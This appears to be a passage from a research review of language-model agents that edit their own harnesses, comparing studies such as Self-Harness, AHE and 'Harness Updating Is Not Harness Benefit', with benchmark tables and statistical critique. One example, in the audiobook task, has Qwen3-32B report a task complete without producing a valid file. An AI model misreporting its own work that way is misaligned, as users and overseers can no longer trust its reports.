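1. Weakness mining. The solver attempts a set of tasks with the current harness. For every failure, the evaluation system records why the test rejected the result, what part the agent's behaviour played in this, and which general habit that behaviour shows. It groups failures only if all three descriptions match. Two runs that both timed out can therefore end up in different groups, for example if one agent waited for a download and the other kept repeating a failed command. The largest and most fixable groups come first in the report to the editor.
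2. Harness proposal. The model, running in its current harness, receives this report, the list of parts it may edit, examples of behaviour to preserve, and summaries of earlier edits. It writes several distinct proposals. Each one addresses a single cause of failure with a small change and states the expected effect and the risks. The model can leave out failures that no harness change seems likely to fix.
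3. Proposal validation. Each candidate runs on the tasks that produced the failures and on a second set whose records the editor never sees. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the loop accepts the edit only when

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and max(Δ₁, Δ₂) > 0.

The loop then merges all compatible edits that passed. It does not measure the merged harness until the start of the next round, so this rule does not catch edits that work separately but interfere with each other when combined.

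The first stage of Self-Harness does much of the diagnosis that Luna got wrong and gives the editor a list of recurring faults, sorted by cause.

The acceptance rule also lowers the demands on the editor, because the loop can make progress even when the average edit is harmful, as long as some edits help. Suppose that one in five of a model's edits raises the score by 5 points and the rest lower it by 3. Without the rule, the average edit changes the score by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.4 points. With perfect measurement, the rule keeps only the edits that raise the score, and the average attempt adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 point.

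Zhang and colleagues started each model with a minimal harness of a short prompt and basic tools for files and shell commands. They used three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld, in which agents complete everyday tasks across simulated apps. The models were MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is much smaller than the other two, with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token. The table shows pass rates on the second set of tasks, with two attempts per task.

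| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |

Scores improved in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen started with the lowest score on every benchmark but gained 14 to 24 points, and on SWE-bench Verified it gained more than either of the larger models. Its final score on Terminal-Bench was still below the other two models' starting scores, so the edits didn't make up for the difference between the models. But they do show that low base capability doesn't prevent useful self-modification.

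Zhang and colleagues call the second set held-out, but the gate uses it to select edits, so it doesn't meet the stricter definition. An edit with no effect would pass the gate a little more than a quarter of the time, because it has a slightly better than even chance of matching or raising the score on each set. The smaller gains may therefore be due to chance. GLM-5's improvement on SWE-bench Verified is one extra success in 66 attempts. This objection doesn't apply to the large gains, such as those on AppWorld, where GLM-5 went from 74 to 140 successes in 180 attempts and Qwen went from 36 to 80.

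A loop that rejects every edit with a measured loss will rarely end below its starting score, so the fact that no model lost ground is weak evidence. A model with nothing useful to propose would have finished at its starting score. The size of Qwen's gains is stronger evidence, because it shows that some of its proposals were good.

Compared with Luna's failure, this result favours the procedure view. Luna solved about half of its held-out Terminal-Bench tasks with Xu's bare seed harness, while Qwen solved 18% of all its Terminal-Bench tasks with the starting harness in Self-Harness. The two tests used different benchmark releases, task selections and harnesses, so the figures give only a rough ranking. But if Luna is the more capable solver, as they suggest, then the weaker solver improved itself under a careful procedure while the stronger one harmed itself under a loose one. The main results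 in Self-Harness compare only each model's first and last harnesses, so they can't show whether the sorted evidence, the small edits or the gate caused the improvement.

The accepted edits were modest. On Terminal-Bench, MiniMax kept three: an instruction to create the required output file early, a reminder about the correct format for images, and a message that tells the agent to change course after 50 tool calls. Qwen's edits included an instruction not to repeat a failed command unchanged. It also added a small piece of code that, after a tool error, tells the solver to create any missing file immediately. In one task, Qwen had written the required script, failed several times to repair it, and then deleted it. With the new harness, it recreated the script, fixed it and tested the output. A fault like this is easy to describe once identified, so editing the harness to address it may have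 required little skill.

### Edits as predictions

Lin and colleagues' system, AHE, gives the editor more freedom than Self-Harness does and relies on records to control its edits. It divides the harness into seven types of component, each stored in its own files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware, skills, helper agent settings, and long-term memory. Middleware is code that runs between the model's steps, for example to intercept an attempt to finish. Skills are instructions that the agent loads only when it needs them. Because each change is a separate entry in a version history, the loop can undo one edit and keep the others.

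The seed harness has a single tool for shell commands. In each round, the solver first attempts each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 twice. A debugging agent then reads the records and writes a report on each task and an overview of them all. The editor can check claims against the original records. For every edit, it must write down the evidence of failure, the suspected cause, the fix, the tasks it expects to repair and the tasks it might break. After the next round of attempts, the loop compares these predictions with the results and reverts edits that did not work. GPT-5.4 serves as solver, debugger and editor, but the editor uses a higher reasoning setting than the solver.

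One run of ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9%. ACE, starting from the same seed, scored 68.9%, and Training-Free GRPO, which adds text distilled from successful runs, scored 72.3%. Neither method can change the code around the model. The differences fit the view that the choice of editable parts matters, but they are small for a test of this size. The 7.3-point gain amounts to 13 more successes in 178 attempts, and Lin and colleagues chose the best of ten versions on the same tasks that had guided the edits. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, which played no part in the search, the chosen version solved only two more problems than the seed (75.6% against 75.2%), though it used 12% fewer tokens.

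The harness also helped other solvers. Without further editing, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen3.6-Plus from 56.2% to 62.5% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 36.5% to 41.6%, though on the same 89 tasks. All three scored lower than GPT-5.4 in the seed harness. They benefited from a harness they hadn't written, as Luna did with Codex, but no one tested whether they could write one.

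To find out which parts were responsible, Lin and colleagues added them to the seed one at a time.

| Part added to the seed harness | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All of them | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The three positive changes add up to 11.1 points, more than the complete harness gained. Lin and colleagues found that several parts require a final check, so an agent with all of them spends steps repeating it. They also conclude that factual structure carries over to new tasks and models while strategy written as prose does not. The ablation supports this only weakly, because the loss from the system prompt is equivalent to two tasks out of 89, and the most useful part, the long-term memory, is also text for the model to read. The memory holds 12 lessons about specific situations,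 such as how to package source files, while the system prompt holds 79 lines of general advice on how to work. The useful distinction may be between specific and general advice.

The editor, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, predicted which tasks each edit would repair and which it might damage. Of the tasks it expected an edit to repair, 33.7% changed from failure to success, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. It was much worse at predicting damage. Only 11.8% of the tasks it marked as at risk got worse, compared with 5.6% for random guesses, and it missed about nine in ten of the tasks that got worse. It could explain why an edit should help but could rarely predict what else the edit would break. This supports the procedure view, because even a strong editor's changes need testing.

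Lin and colleagues' results don't establish the larger claim that observability, rather than ability, is the bottleneck. Their ablation tests components of the finished harness, and GPT-5.4 was the only editor. To establish the claim, they would have had to remove the reports or the predictions and see whether the gain disappeared, or repeat the loop with a weaker editor.

The editor also had guides from separate agents outside the loop, which studied the underlying framework's source code and searched the web during the first round. The web agent had instructions to find system prompts, code, measured results and failed ideas from the leading agents on Terminal-Bench. An editor with such a guide doesn't have to rely only on its own ideas, which SICA's model had struggled to produce.

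### A thesis on the limits of prompt-based improvement

All three systems test their edits on a fixed set of tasks that they can rerun. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) object that most reported gains come from one-shot optimization of this kind, while a deployed agent keeps encountering new tasks and failures.

*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, tests an improvement procedure under harder conditions. The agents meet each task only once and must collect reusable lessons as they go, as in work where actions have lasting consequences and a retry may be impossible. They use ACE, which lets them add to a written playbook but not change any code.

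Hu first asked whether the part of the system that writes the playbook could itself learn from experience. He built two versions that kept their own memory between episodes, one of which had practised beforehand on repeated attempts. On AppWorld, neither reliably outperformed the corresponding version without this memory. In an experiment with a smaller model, the version with memory wrote a much longer playbook and did worse.

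Next, Hu ran ACE on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied test of tool use, and found no consistent improvement over agents that did not adapt. To see why, he built an automated process that examined 74 frequently failed tasks, using the agents' records and the benchmark's internal files. It reported problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks and also found evidence of a mistake by the agent in 35. Because Hu selected tasks that agents often failed, these figures don't indicate how many Toolathlon tasks are faulty. They do mean that an agent trying to learn from one of these failures may look for a mistake it didn't make.

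In his thesis, Hu made the improvement process more sophisticated, but the results did not reliably improve, so a more elaborate procedure is not always better. His result with the smaller model suggests that letting text accumulate without pruning hurts weaker models' performance more, although one experiment can't settle that.

It is much weaker evidence for a capability threshold. Hu names three likely bottlenecks: whether experience recurs from task to task, whether the stored lessons are in a usable form, and whether the agent can tell what caused a failure. The first depends on the tasks, while the other two depend partly on the model and partly on the kind of evidence and editing that people provide. Self-Harness achieved large gains on AppWorld, where it could sort failures by cause, change code as well as text, and rerun tasks before accepting an edit. An agent that sees each task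 only once can't check its edits by rerunning tasks. The contrast suggests that these features matter, though the models and the measures of progress also differed.

### The wording of the update prompt

These experiments support the claim that procedure matters, but they provide little evidence about prompt design in the narrow sense. Lee and colleagues varied the evidence, and Hu varied the playbook writer's memory. The main results of Self-Harness and of Lin and colleagues compare the harness before and after the whole loop. None of these comparisons changes only the wording of the update prompt.

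STOP comes closest to a controlled comparison. In it, describing the goal in English instead of code reduced the number of non-trivial improvements. But this changed more than the wording, because English leaves parts of a goal undefined that code would specify exactly.

The strongest claim that wording matters comes from informal, practical advice by Lee and colleagues. They call the text of the skill, the written instructions to their editor, "the strongest lever on whether the loop works". They report that revising it had more effect than changing the number of rounds or candidates, and they recommend several short trial runs just to improve it. They say these are engineering lessons, not scientific claims, and they give no scores for different versions of the text. Their advice deserves some weight because they watched many runs, but it is still an impression formed with one strong editor.

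Lee and colleagues advise developers to specify the goal, the required output and the forbidden actions, and to leave the diagnosis to the model, whereas Lin and colleagues prescribe the diagnosis in detail in their update prompt. They tell the editor which report to read first, to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task, and to try a different type of component if a fault survives two rounds. They also ban changes to the model's settings because these "consistently cause broad, hard-to-diagnose regressions", which sounds like a lesson from earlier runs. Both approaches produced gains on Terminal-Bench 2, so a strong editor may work with either. A weaker one might need the detailed instructions, or might follow them badly, as GPT-5-Nano seemed to do with repeated reminders to make tools.

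Without such tests, experiments that change the editor but keep the wording are also hard to interpret. *HERO* (2026), a paper on program generation, used Meta-Harness as a baseline with GPT-5 as the editor and kept the original skill instructions, which Lee and colleagues had refined while working with Claude. If GPT-5 does worse with them, it may be a weaker editor, or the instructions may suit Claude better. Xu's comparison of Sol and Luna has the same weakness.

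The separate evidence on prompts inside the harness is mixed. Most of the edits that Self-Harness kept on Terminal-Bench were written instructions, and the weakest model gained a lot from them. The system prompt GPT-5.4 wrote for itself did not help when Lin and colleagues tested it alone. In the Meta-Harness run, an instruction to clean up appeared to lower the solver's score by five or six points, while according to the editor's notes, the opposite instruction raised the score by 18 points in an earlier run. A single sentence can evidently change how a solver behaves. Whether a sentence in the update prompt can do the same for an editor may depend on the length of the run. Lee and colleagues have the impression that, after enough rounds, the accumulated records often influence the editor more than its instructions do. A test of wording that looked only at the end of a long run could therefore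 miss a large effect in the first few rounds.

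## The case that editing a harness and using it are separate abilities

A model that modifies its own harness must both edit the harness and solve tasks with it, so a low score after the edits could come from either. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, did better with the Codex harness as a solver but failed as an editor. To find out whether the two abilities usually go together, researchers have to test models with harnesses that other models edited.

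Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with seven models in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*. They are a different team from the one behind AHE, whose first author is also called Lin. They conclude that weak and strong models write about equally useful edits but differ a lot in how much they gain from them. If they are right, a weak model that fails to improve itself does so mostly because it makes poor use of the edits when solving tasks.

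### Pairing editors with solvers

The seven models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-9B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. All seven served as editors, and all except Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, also served as solvers. Every model edited harnesses for Opus, Sonnet and Qwen3-235B, and those three also edited harnesses for all six solvers.

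Lin and colleagues define one measure for each job. In terms of the gain Δ(f, e, p), they are:

Updating(e) = average of Δ(f, e, p) over the three solvers f

Benefit(f) = largest Δ(f, e, p) over the three editors e

The experiment used three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified supplied 500 bug reports. MCP-Atlas supplied 500 requests that each need three to six calls to external services, such as calendars and databases. SkillsBench has 86 tasks from 11 fields, including data analysis and audio production.

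The solver attempted the tasks in batches. After each batch, the editor received the run records, scores and grader feedback, and edited the harness for the next one. Each task was scored once, on an attempt made before the editor had seen it, so the editor could not raise a score by memorising an answer. The final score averages over all the batches, including early ones in which the harness had hardly changed, so it probably understates what the finished harness could do.

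Every editor had the same system prompt and received evidence in the same format. On SWE-bench Verified and SkillsBench, editors could write only skills, which the solver opens on demand. On MCP-Atlas, they could also rewrite the solver's system prompt and add notes to its memory. No editor could change the tools or the control code.

### How much the choice of editor mattered

The table shows each editor's average gain over the three solvers, in percentage points.

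| Editor | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The best and worst editors differ by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. On average across the three benchmarks, edits by Qwen3.5-9B added 3.9 points and edits by Opus 4.6, a far stronger model, added 4.4.

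In one SkillsBench task, for example, Opus, working without any skills, did not filter out unfinished jobs when it analysed a stream of events, and it received only partial credit. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote a skill for this kind of problem. The two skills contained the same five steps and differed only in how to implement them, and Opus solved the task completely with either one. An editor that has the records and the grader's feedback may need little ability to write down a missing step.

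Qwen3-32B is the clearest example of a model that edits harnesses well but gains little from using an edited one. Its edits raised Qwen3-235B's score on SWE-bench Verified by 19.1 points, more than Opus's edits did. But when Qwen3-32B was the solver on the same benchmark, its score rose by at most 4.4 points, whichever of the three models edited its harness.

The evidence that editors are equally good is weaker. Lin and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs of the editing process. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score from one run per task has a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. Averaging over three solvers reduces this to about 0.9. With seven equally skilled editors, chance alone would produce a gap of about 2.3 points between the best and the worst, which matches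 the gap in the table for that benchmark.

The SWE-bench results show no sign that the editors differ, but they are too noisy to rule out a real difference. The 0.6-point gap between Opus and Qwen3.5-9B has a standard error of at least 1.2 points, not counting random variation in the editing itself. Opus could be two or three points better as an editor, which would be a large share of the total gain of about seven points.

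Most of the SWE-bench gain also comes from a single solver. Qwen3-235B gained 14.3 to 19.3 points depending on the editor, while Opus and Sonnet gained 0 to 3.6. The SWE-bench column therefore mainly shows that all seven editors could help Qwen3-235B. On MCP-Atlas, Opus was the best editor, and its edits added more than three times as much as Qwen3.5-9B's. On SkillsBench, Qwen3.5-9B came first largely because Sonnet solved six more tasks with that editor's skills, although they helped Opus less than any other editor's did.

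SkillsBench is too small to settle such questions, since it has only 86 tasks and each is worth 1.2 points. According to the appendix, its scores are averages over five attempts per task. But every published score matches a whole number of tasks, which would be an odd coincidence if the scores were really averaged that way.

Editors can't differ much if the procedure allows only small gains. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), Opus 4.6 wrote skills for itself in a loop that also developed tests for them, and its SkillsBench score rose from 30.6% to 71.1%. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, Opus gained at most 5.8 points on that benchmark with any editor. The procedures differ in several ways, but the contrast suggests that Lin and colleagues' procedure used only part of Opus's editing ability. Writing short instructions is also easier than writing the code that manages an agent's history, the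 task Luna got wrong.

Lin and colleagues advise developers to spend their budget on a strong solver rather than a strong editor. In support, they note that Opus with its least helpful editor still scored 18.6 to 35.2 points higher than Qwen3-235B with its most helpful one. But Opus had started 20.9 to 53.5 points ahead, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of editing. The advice is sensible for tasks like these because cheap editors did about as well as expensive ones. However, nobody has tested it on edits to agent code.

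Three of the pairings are strict self-modification. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus gained 2.2 points from its own edits, Sonnet gained 2.4 and Qwen3-235B gained 19.3. On MCP-Atlas, Opus gained 3.4 points and Sonnet gained 3.0, while Qwen3-235B lost 0.7. Qwen3-235B had the same weights and update prompt on both benchmarks.

### Which solvers gained

The next table shows each solver's score with the seed harness and with the harness from whichever of the three editors helped it most. The gain is in brackets.

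| Solver | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% → 8.0% (+4.4) | 3.6% → 4.6% (+1.0) | 0.0% → 5.8% (+5.8) |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% → 40.0% (+19.3) | 25.0% → 29.3% (+4.3) | 4.7% → 5.8% (+1.1) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% → 42.0% (+15.8) | 28.0% → 35.0% (+7.0) | 0.0% → 7.0% (+7.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% → 68.4% (+2.4) | 42.4% → 46.0% (+3.6) | 5.8% → 20.9% (+15.1) |
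| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% → 76.0% (+2.8) | 54.0% → 57.2% (+3.2) | 24.4% → 27.9% (+3.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% → 76.8% (+2.6) | 61.0% → 64.6% (+3.6) | 25.6% → 31.4% (+5.8) |

On SWE-bench Verified, the two mid-strength solvers gained a lot, while the weakest solver and the three strongest gained little. MCP-Atlas shows a similar pattern with a lower peak, at GPT-OSS-120B. SkillsBench shows no clear pattern, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that its results are noisy among solvers whose initial scores are near zero.

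The strong solvers may have gained less because they had fewer failures left to fix. One way to check is to divide each gain by the room above the base score:

share of room closed = gain / (100 − base score)

For Qwen3-32B on SWE-bench Verified, this is 4.4 / 96.4, or 4.6%. A second check uses the average of the three gains instead of the largest, because picking the best of three noisy results inflates the gain. If edits had no effect and each score varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of three would still show an average gain of about 1.3 points.

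| Solver on SWE-bench Verified | Largest gain | Share of room closed | Average gain over three editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.4 | 4.6% | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.3 | 24.3% | 17.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8 | 21.4% | 12.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4 | 7.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 10.4% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6 | 10.1% | 2.4 |

The hump remains after both checks, so a ceiling at 100% can't fully explain it. Haiku's average gain is close to zero because only Sonnet's edits helped it.

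The evidence for the weak end of the hump is stronger than the evidence for the strong end. Qwen3-32B had the most room to improve and still gained little. At the strong end, the calculation assumes that a better harness could help with every remaining task, but the problems Opus still fails are probably harder than those Qwen3-235B fails. If the highest score reachable with this kind of edit were about 82.5%, Opus would have closed as large a share of the remaining room as Qwen3-235B. Haiku would still have closed less than half the share that either of them did, so it is better evidence that something besides a ceiling limits strong solvers.

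On MCP-Atlas, most of the drop in gains among strong solvers disappears when each gain is divided by the solver's room for improvement. GPT-OSS-120B closed 9.7% of its room and Opus closed 9.2%, while Qwen3-32B closed only 1.0%. The weakest solver therefore gained little on both large benchmarks, but only SWE-bench Verified provides good evidence that strong solvers' smaller gains are not fully explained by having fewer failures left to fix.

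Other studies disagree about which models gain most. Xu notes that in HarnessX, another system for evolving harnesses, the weakest solver gained most. This need not contradict the hump, because the weakest model in one study may be in the middle of the range in another. Results can also depend on how the harness's advantage is measured. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five harnesses on small models, from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, and the harness seemed to matter more or less as the models grew, depending on the measure.

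### Failures to load and to follow

To explain the weak end of the hump, Lin and colleagues examined the solvers' runs on SkillsBench. A skill helps only if the solver opens it and follows it. They counted how often solvers opened at least one skill. When a solver had opened one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the skill into a checklist and judged whether the run had followed it, without being told which model had produced the run.

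| Solver | Runs that loaded a skill | Loaded runs that followed it | Loaded runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25.1% | 14.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.6% | 44.2% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.4% | 60.0% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.1% | 35.0% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.9% | 73.0% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.7% | 75.7% | 17.7% |

Qwen3-235B shows why loading and following need separate measures. It opened skills as often as Opus but followed them less than half as often.

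The models also followed skills less closely as a run went on. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B scored 0.52 just after loading a skill, 0.22 around the middle of the run and 0.13 at the end. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.67 to 0.43, and Opus from 0.89 to 0.80. Lin and colleagues infer that weak models understand the skill reasonably well when they open it but lose track of it over many steps.

In one task, for example, Qwen3-32B had to turn an essay into an audiobook. The skill listed several ways to produce speech, each a fallback for the one before. The first stopped with a missing-file error, and the model never tried the others. Ten turns into the run, it reported the task complete without having produced a valid file. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) analysed runs in which agents had skills and found failures of this kind in 10.0% of them. Agents often applied reasonable guidance mechanically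 or missed a condition attached to it.

Some loading failures have more to do with the harness than with the model. In a 3D graphics task, Qwen3-32B identified the right skill but put the request to load it in the same message as its analysis and plan. SkillsBench accepts only one kind of action per message, so it rejected the request. Under Shah and Kathrotia's rule, this is a fault in the harness, because the model chose the right skill and the software rejected the format of the request. A few lines of code could have separated the request from the rest of the message, but no editor could add them because the procedure allowed changes only to the skills.

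Strong models also fail to load skills when there are too many to choose from. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, gave agents the right skills for each SkillsBench task and then added irrelevant ones. With 1,000 extra skills, three open-weight models opened 27.4% of the relevant ones, down from 73.6%. In a smaller test, Opus 4.6's rate fell from 81.3% to 30.9%.

When Liu and colleagues asked the three open-weight models only to pick skills from the full list, without doing the task, the models still found 73.9% of the relevant ones. On ten of the tasks, telling agents to consider the skills before starting work raised the share they opened from 18.6% to 44.6%. Skill loading therefore depends on the solver's prompt and the size of the library as well as on the model. A self-modifying agent that keeps adding skills could make its own library harder to use.

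It is less clear how much these failures reduce the gains. On SkillsBench, where Lin and colleagues measured the failures, Qwen3-32B gained 5.8 points, the same as Opus. Qwen3-235B followed only 35% of the skills it loaded on SkillsBench, yet it had the largest gain of any model tested on SWE-bench Verified. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, when Opus 4.6 stopped loading skills, the share of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%.

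The success rates in the table are also hard to reconcile with the main results. Even if Opus had solved every task in which it loaded no skill, its overall score would be about 21%, but its reported scores with edited harnesses range from 26.7% to 31.4%. The two sets of figures must come from different runs or different scoring. The loading and following rates are still useful for comparing the models, but not for calculating how many points each failure lowered a score.

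In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) removed the loading problem by putting the full text of every skill into the solver's prompt. They repeated the whole process three times for each model and measured the results on separate test tasks from five benchmarks. Average performance improved by 12.3% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 17.5% for a 9-billion one and 23.9% for a 27-billion one. The largest model solved only 39.4% of tasks without skills, so all three may be on the rising side of the hump. Better loading can't explain why larger models gained more, though they may also have written better skills for themselves.

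In a simulation of household tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 63.4% with skills it had evolved itself and 70.2% with skills evolved by the 27-billion-parameter model. Tang and colleagues conclude that discovering skills and carrying them out are distinct abilities. But the smaller model's higher score with the larger one's skills also counts against the claim that the models are equally good editors.

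A weak solver can also load and follow a harness and still gain nothing, because it lacks the ability to do the task. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that three small models, whose plans on a planning benchmark had scored only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 1, gained nothing beyond noise in five rounds of harness evolution. One of them delivered a finished plan in 71% of runs instead of 61%, but the extra plans were poor. Four of the five evolution runs that started with plans scoring at least 0.27 produced clear gains on the development tasks.

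### The same harness with different solvers

The benefit measure has a flaw that more repetitions would not fix. Each solver received edits based on its own runs, so two solvers with the same editor ended up with different harnesses. A solver might gain little because it can't use a good harness, or because its runs gave the editor poor evidence. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills based on runs from several models reached 73.1% on test tasks, while skills based on one model's runs reached 36.0% to 59.4%. When the runs came from a single model, weaker models' runs were more useful than stronger models' runs.

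Giving every solver the same finished harness avoids this problem. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, using seven kinds of office and software work, including payroll audits, stock alerts and website management. They evolved one harness per task, with Qwen3-Coder-30B as the solver and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro as the editor, and kept only edits that improved the results. Then they ran Gemini as the solver in these harnesses, which it had edited in response to Qwen's failures.

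On held-out tasks, Qwen's average score rose from 29.2% to 78.0%, and Gemini's rose from 84.4% to 93.6%. Qwen gained about five times as many points, but it had far more room to improve. Qwen closed 69% of the gap to a perfect score and Gemini closed 59%, so relative to its room for improvement, the stronger model benefited almost as much from the harness.

Two-thirds of Gemini's gain came from the stock alerts task, where its score rose from 51.7% to 94.4%. The harness for that task had a new tool for listing the whole catalogue and a rule that the agent must process every low-stock item. Gemini also improved on browser automation and website management. It stayed about the same on three tasks and fell from 97.2% to 93.2% on budget approval. The edits for budget approval included an explicit plan in a fixed order, which Gemini may not have needed because it already failed so rarely.

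Yu and colleagues also counted how often each model used six kinds of edit. Both models used five of them, including new tools and reminders of the rules, in more than 93% of runs. The sixth was a set of written recipes for calculations with several steps, which Gemini used in 94.2% of runs and Qwen in only 30.8%. This matches the pattern on SkillsBench, where weaker models had the most trouble with procedures they had to carry through several stages. But Gemini had written the recipes, so they may have suited Gemini better than they suited Qwen.

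*Branch2Skill* (2026) reports similar results for skills that GPT-5.5 edited based on runs of the weaker GPT-5.4. The spreadsheet skill raised GPT-5.5's score by 31.8 points and the weaker GPT-5.4-mini's by 10.7. A skill for mathematics problems helped GPT-5.4-mini more, raising its score by 21.6 points, compared with 18.9 for GPT-5.5. As in the office tasks, the stronger solver was also the editor, and nobody has repeated either test with a harness that a weak model wrote.

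Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen on Gemini's successful runs in the evolved harnesses, which tested whether a solver benefits more when it uses a harness more. This training changed the model's weights, so it goes beyond self-modification as defined here. The trained model used the calculation recipes in 76.1% of runs, up from 30.8%, but its average score fell from 78.0% to 63.1%. It had learned to plan like Gemini but couldn't carry out the plans. In one payroll audit, it produced the correct output and displayed it 29 times but never submitted it. Loading and following rates therefore can't replace measuring the gain directly.

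## The case that a harness only draws out ability the model already has

Gemini 3.1 Pro already rarely failed at budget approval, and it gained nothing from the harness for that task. The elicitation view explains such cases by holding that the model's ability sets the upper limit on performance, and that a harness can only bring performance closer to that limit.

Let S*(f) stand for the best score that solver f could reach in any harness of a certain kind. The gain from self-modification then has an upper limit:

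Δ(f, e, p) ≤ S*(f) − S(f, h₀)

The model and the seed harness determine the size of this gap, and the loop closes more or less of it depending on the editor and the procedure. Better prompting can therefore help a lot when the seed is crude, but it can't help when the seed already lets the model do its best. The qualifier "of a certain kind" is needed because without it a harness could contain the answers or call a stronger model, and any solver could then reach 100%.

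Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the main model in SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in a simple harness and 62.2% in the best publicly known one, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). SICA ended at 53% and the Darwin Gödel Machine at 50%, both below what people had already achieved with the same model. The comparison is rough, since SICA ran on only 50 tasks with a short time limit, and the best public harness had steps designed for this benchmark. Still, it fits the view that self-modification mostly recovered performance that a poor starting harness had held back.

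### One recipe, eight languages and three models

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this view more directly in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*. They ran the same improvement loop on bug-fixing tasks in eight programming languages with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5-mini. All 24 combinations of language and model started from the same seed harness, which had a two-sentence system prompt, the task with instructions for submitting a patch, and one shell tool.

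The loop ran for three rounds on 20 training tasks per language. After the solver's attempts, an analyser investigated each failed run. It could read the run record, the submitted patch, the test output and the grader's report of the stage at which the patch failed. The editor received these diagnoses, sorted by cause, and could change the prompt, the tools, a memory of at most 12 short lessons, and hooks, which are pieces of code that can send the solver a reminder at a particular step. Like the editor in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, it had to predict which tasks each edit would repair or damage. If no version matched or beat the seed on the 20 tasks, the loop returned the seed.

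The table shows the share of held-out tasks solved with the seed harness and with the evolved one.

| Language | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 12.9% → 87.1% | 34.3% → 65.7% | 22.9% → 27.1% |
| Java | 2.9% → 82.9% | 24.3% → 54.3% | 22.9% → 28.6% |
| C | 30.0% → 81.7% | 38.3% → 65.0% | 28.3% → 36.7% |
| JavaScript | 31.5% → 75.9% | 38.9% → 59.3% | 33.3% → 31.5% |
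| TypeScript | 34.6% → 86.5% | 44.2% → 63.5% | 46.2% → 44.2% |
| Rust | 11.1% → 72.2% | 18.5% → 35.2% | 24.1% → 20.4% |
| Go | 13.0% → 37.0% | 18.5% → 33.3% | 22.2% → 22.2% |
| Python | 75.0% → 73.2% | 73.2% → 66.1% | 67.9% → 67.9% |

Haiku and DeepSeek improved in every language except Python. GPT-5-mini did not improve by more than chance could explain in any language. The average gain across the eight languages was 48 points for Haiku, 19 for DeepSeek and 1 for GPT-5-mini.

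Yang and colleagues state that they held out 50 tasks per language and ran each one three times, but their percentages correspond to 26 to 35 tasks per language, 235 in all, with two runs each. Across two harnesses and three models, that gives exactly the 2,820 held-out runs they report. They also ran the loop only once per combination. Haiku's gains are far too large for this to matter, but differences of a few points in the table mean little.

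### Recoverable defects

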